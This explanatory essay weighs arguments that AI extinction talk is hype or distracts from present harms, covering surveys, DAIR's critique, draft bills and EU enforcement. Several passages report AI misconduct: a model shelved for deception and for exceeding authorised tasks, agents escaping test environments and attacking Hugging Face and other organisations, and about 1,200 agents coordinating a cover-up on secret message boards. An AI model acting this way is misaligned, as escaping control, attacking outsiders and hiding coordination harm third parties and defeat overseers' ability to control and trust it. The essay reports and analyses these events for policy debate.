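Many people who warn of AI doom have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and in September 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Techdirt counters that some people make their living from the panic itself. It names Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and considers them worse than OpenAI's chief executive, who at least has products to market. That may be a reason to check their claims carefully, but it applies equally to anyone who earns a living by warning about something, including professional critics of hype.

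The best evidence about motives comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that questioned experts who had signed the pause letter early on. Most of the 37 participants agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many neither expected a pause nor argued for one, and their worries about AI went well beyond extinction. This makes it hard to treat the signers as a single group of doomsayers, and even harder to treat them as salespeople for AI. The study is less useful for detecting self-interest, because it relied on what the signers said about themselves and the interviewees approved how the paper represented them. Some signers certainly had business interests, including Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability.

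### Inflated power and the risk of extinction

Some of the AI industry's fiercest opponents now think "hype" is the wrong complaint. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer list the claim that doomerism is advertising among the standard arguments of AI criticism, and they call this whole approach "dangerously inadequate". They point to people who have lost visas because of AI tools and to a growing crisis over jobs. Software that can do this has power over people, regardless of how intelligent it is.

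Narayanan and Kapoor may well have been right about GPT-4's intelligence, but their objection to exam scores does not establish how capable later systems are. The objection does not apply when a system solves a problem nobody had solved before, because such a problem had no known answer. A critic who says that doom warners exaggerate AI's abilities therefore has to check that claim against the newest systems.

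An AI system could be very capable without threatening human extinction. To kill everyone, it would also have to act against people's wishes, get the means to do so and defeat attempts to stop it, and brilliance at mathematics is not evidence that any of this will happen.

Skill at AI research is more relevant to the scenario that worried the employees in July. But even if a system does much of a laboratory's research, it does not follow that each generation will produce the next one faster, or that people will lose control of the process.

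OpenAI's difficulties with GPT-6.1 Astra come closest to the fear itself, because they concern control. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems were more deception and trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. So a leading laboratory had trained a very capable model and could not make it behave well enough to sell. Deceiving people in a test is still far from seizing a weapons laboratory, and in this case the tests caught the problems and the company held the model back. It released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

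Faults such as deceiving people and exceeding instructions also count against the idea that danger sells. A rumour that a model is too brilliant to release might excite investors, but customers would regard a model with these faults as defective.

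## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms and company responsibility

In his May 2026 essay, Loeb worries that even an accurate warning about extinction could draw attention away from other dangers. The dangers he has in mind differ from those that most critics of the AI industry raise.

### Vivid dangers and dull ones

Loeb suggests that vivid dangers, including extinction, inescapable surveillance and mass layoffs, may distract people from boring ones. Other critics contrast future dangers with present ones. This is a different distinction, because a boring danger can also lie far in the future.

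Loeb wants people to watch the technical standards that organisations adopt to save money, as they once adopted two-digit years. He names no AI standard that worries him, so the following example is invented. Suppose banks agree on a short message that an AI program sends to show that a customer has authorised a payment. To keep it short, they include the fact that she agreed but leave out what she agreed to. This works well while such programs only buy groceries, but it becomes a problem when they start taking out loans, and by then thousands of other systems depend on the message.

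He also points to companies that are building AI into finance, telecommunications, and oil and gas. People already discuss how much water and electricity AI consumes. Loeb also asks what happens once the systems that supply water and electricity rely on AI, because a fault in one could spread to the rest. Officials had the same fear about Y2K. President Clinton said in 1998 that an unrepaired fault might cause only "a rash of annoyances" but could also affect electric power. Loeb's evidence that AI is now in a similar position is thin. He cites an article on banking from MIT's business school, and nothing for telecommunications or oil and gas.

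Such systems would leave people who refuse to use AI dependent on the choices of those who build it. Loeb closes with an idea from Robert Bemer, who warned early about two-digit years. In 1974 Bemer wrote that "we are at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational", and wondered whether the United States might one day add a "Human Protection Agency" to its Environmental Protection Agency. Loeb suggests that day may be coming soon, but doesn't say what the agency would do. The comparison with pollution is still a good one, because nobody can opt out of dirty air, so governments inspect factories instead of leaving people to protect themselves.

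### A customer who never uses AI

Imagine a woman who has never opened a chatbot. Her bank uses AI to detect fraud, and her power company uses it to decide which customers to disconnect for not paying. After an update, the bank's software mistakes her usual electricity payment for fraud and blocks it. The power company's software records a missed payment, sends two emails that she doesn't see, and cuts her off. Several parties made choices that led to this:

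- the AI developer released the update;
- a software firm built the fraud detector on the developer's model and sold it to the bank;
- the bank let the detector block payments without a human check;
- the power company let its program disconnect people whom no employee had telephoned;
- regulators allowed both companies to work this way.

Each party can blame another. To decide who is responsible, someone has to ask who should have tested the update, whether the woman could have reached a person with the authority to help, and who pays for her losses. A committee investigating whether AI will kill everyone has no reason to ask these questions. It will invite the head of an AI laboratory to testify rather than the manager who bought the bank's software.

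But the committee might not have invited that manager anyway. Banks and power companies used computers for decades before many people worried about AI extinction, and few people took an interest in how those companies bought their software. A critic who says that talk of extinction distracts people has to show that they would otherwise have paid attention to present harms.

### The charge from DAIR

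The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development, made a stronger version of the charge in 2023. Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the letter, which had cited their 2021 paper on language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

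When the extinction statement followed in May, DAIR research engineer Dylan Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Baker argued that such talk distracts the public and regulators from harms that include exploited labour, stolen data and resource use that worsens climate change. Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. His reply explains what he intended, whereas Baker had objected to the effect of such talk.

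DAIR blames companies more directly than Loeb does. Loeb jokes that the villains behind Y2K were efficiency and cost effectiveness, and he worries mainly about systems that might fail. DAIR lists harms that companies cause while building and running their products, even when those products work perfectly.

"Distraction" could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that lawmakers spend less time on them, or that companies escape legal responsibility for them. Each could happen without the others.

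### Public concern

The best evidence about the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, in which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each of several possible outcomes, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it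 would matter.

In the February and June studies, the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in February they rose by 0.18 points. Participants in the June study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

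In one contrary result, from May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger June study. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Emma Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

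Such an experiment also has limits. Participants can rate two dangers as equally serious, but newspapers have limited space. If an editor drops a story about exploited workers to make room for one about extinction, readers never see it, and an experiment in which researchers choose the headlines can't measure that effect. Five headlines are also far fewer than people see over years of coverage.

The experiments test DAIR's charge better than Loeb's. The immediate harms that worried participants most included bias, misinformation and job losses, which newspapers cover often. Few people in any group were likely thinking about data standards. If Loeb is right, stories about deepfakes and layoffs could distract people from these standards as much as stories about extinction do.

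Doom warnings may also work poorly for the people who issue them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI rules. They found that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. On this account, the problem is more that the warnings fail to move the public than that they distract it.

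### Lawmakers' time

Distraction is more plausible in a legislature than in a survey, because legislators have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found few signs that fear of extinction had taken over lawmaking. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though some trade-offs may exist. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,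 which issued the pause letter, but anyone can check these examples. A more serious weakness is that the examples come from 2024 or earlier, before the warnings reached their present volume.

By late 2026 Congress had done little about either extinction risk or the present harms of AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled because Republicans followed President Trump in dismissing calls for regulation, and that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. If extinction had been taking up lawmakers' time, one would expect some laws about it. General opposition to regulation better explains the lack of laws on either danger.

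The better evidence for DAIR's side is a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

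Suppose the bank's faulty software had frozen a million accounts and cost each customer $500. The $500 million total would be half the threshold. Even if each customer had lost $2,000, for a total of $2 billion, the government could not use this power, because an ordinary mistake is not one of the three causes. The draft would also override some state AI laws. If those included laws protecting people from faulty automated decisions, a bill about catastrophe would directly weaken protection against present harms.

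Yet the people most worried about catastrophe were among those who attacked Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of Congress, and wrote that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. After the protests, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). These critics read the company's bill closely because they feared extinction.

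### Company liability

Europe is a test of whether anyone will hold AI companies responsible for damage that has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

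The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and demanded more. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In December, Stanciuc (2026) cited a Bloomberg report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

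People who fear losing control of AI have long asked whether a model can escape its test environment. Here officials are asking two named companies that question about actual break-ins, so it also addresses present harms and company responsibility. It is hard to tell how much fear of extinction influenced the Act, but that fear clearly has not prevented the inquiry.

The companies may still avoid a penalty. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. If they are right, the gap in accountability comes from the wording of an exemption, the kind of dull detail that Loeb wants people to notice. Even a large fine would not by itself compensate the organisations the agents attacked.

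In the United States, the most prominent proposal for binding rules comes from one of the companies under scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September and set out principles for a law in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working in the laboratories, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the overall pace. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He writes that how great the danger is depends largely on AI's developers and the societies that govern it, which is close to Loeb's view. But none of his five principles covers labour, data or compensation for people whom AI has harmed.

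According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a related suspicion about the September essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable, while Sacks advises a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

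The October draft gives the suspicion some support, because it would have let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Amodei's November principles are harder to dismiss as self-serving, because a limit on using AI to build better AI would restrict the company that is ahead. Whether the principles would bind Anthropic in practice depends on thresholds and penalties, as the October draft showed.

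### Whether fear helps to hold companies to account

The summer's break-ins also divided critics of the industry. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, David Futrelle urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. He relies more on what the agents did than on what executives say. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards they built to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face and plan a cover-up. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

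That estimate is a personal judgement, with no agreed scale for measuring it. But Futrelle can justify regulation without it. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers has caused a present harm, and readers can want it held responsible whether or not they think the next attack could cause extinction.

Four days earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that doom talk makes matters worse. He agrees that AI already does harm, accuses the leading companies of hubris, and accepts that many of their employees sincerely fear extinction. But he thinks a decade of doom warnings has made the companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more whenever someone says AI will kill everyone.

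Marcus offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Swoboda and colleagues considered the same claim and found a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but investors had just seen a product that millions of people wanted.

Amodei's account supports Marcus better. He writes that concern about AI's risks led to Anthropic's founding, on the theory that a careful company could set an example. He also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI's founders gave a similar justification in 2015. Fear of catastrophe therefore helped to create two of the companies that critics now want to restrain, even if it did not bring in most of their money.

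Talk of extinction has since helped outsiders restrain AI companies, at least a little. Safety advocates made Anthropic reconsider a weak bill, and European officials are asking how agents got out of their test environments. This does little to help the woman whose power company cut her off. She needs rules about when a bank or a utility may let software act without a person checking its decisions, and neither Anthropic's draft nor Amodei's five principles would provide them. But nobody has shown that lawmakers would have written those rules if they had heard less about extinction.
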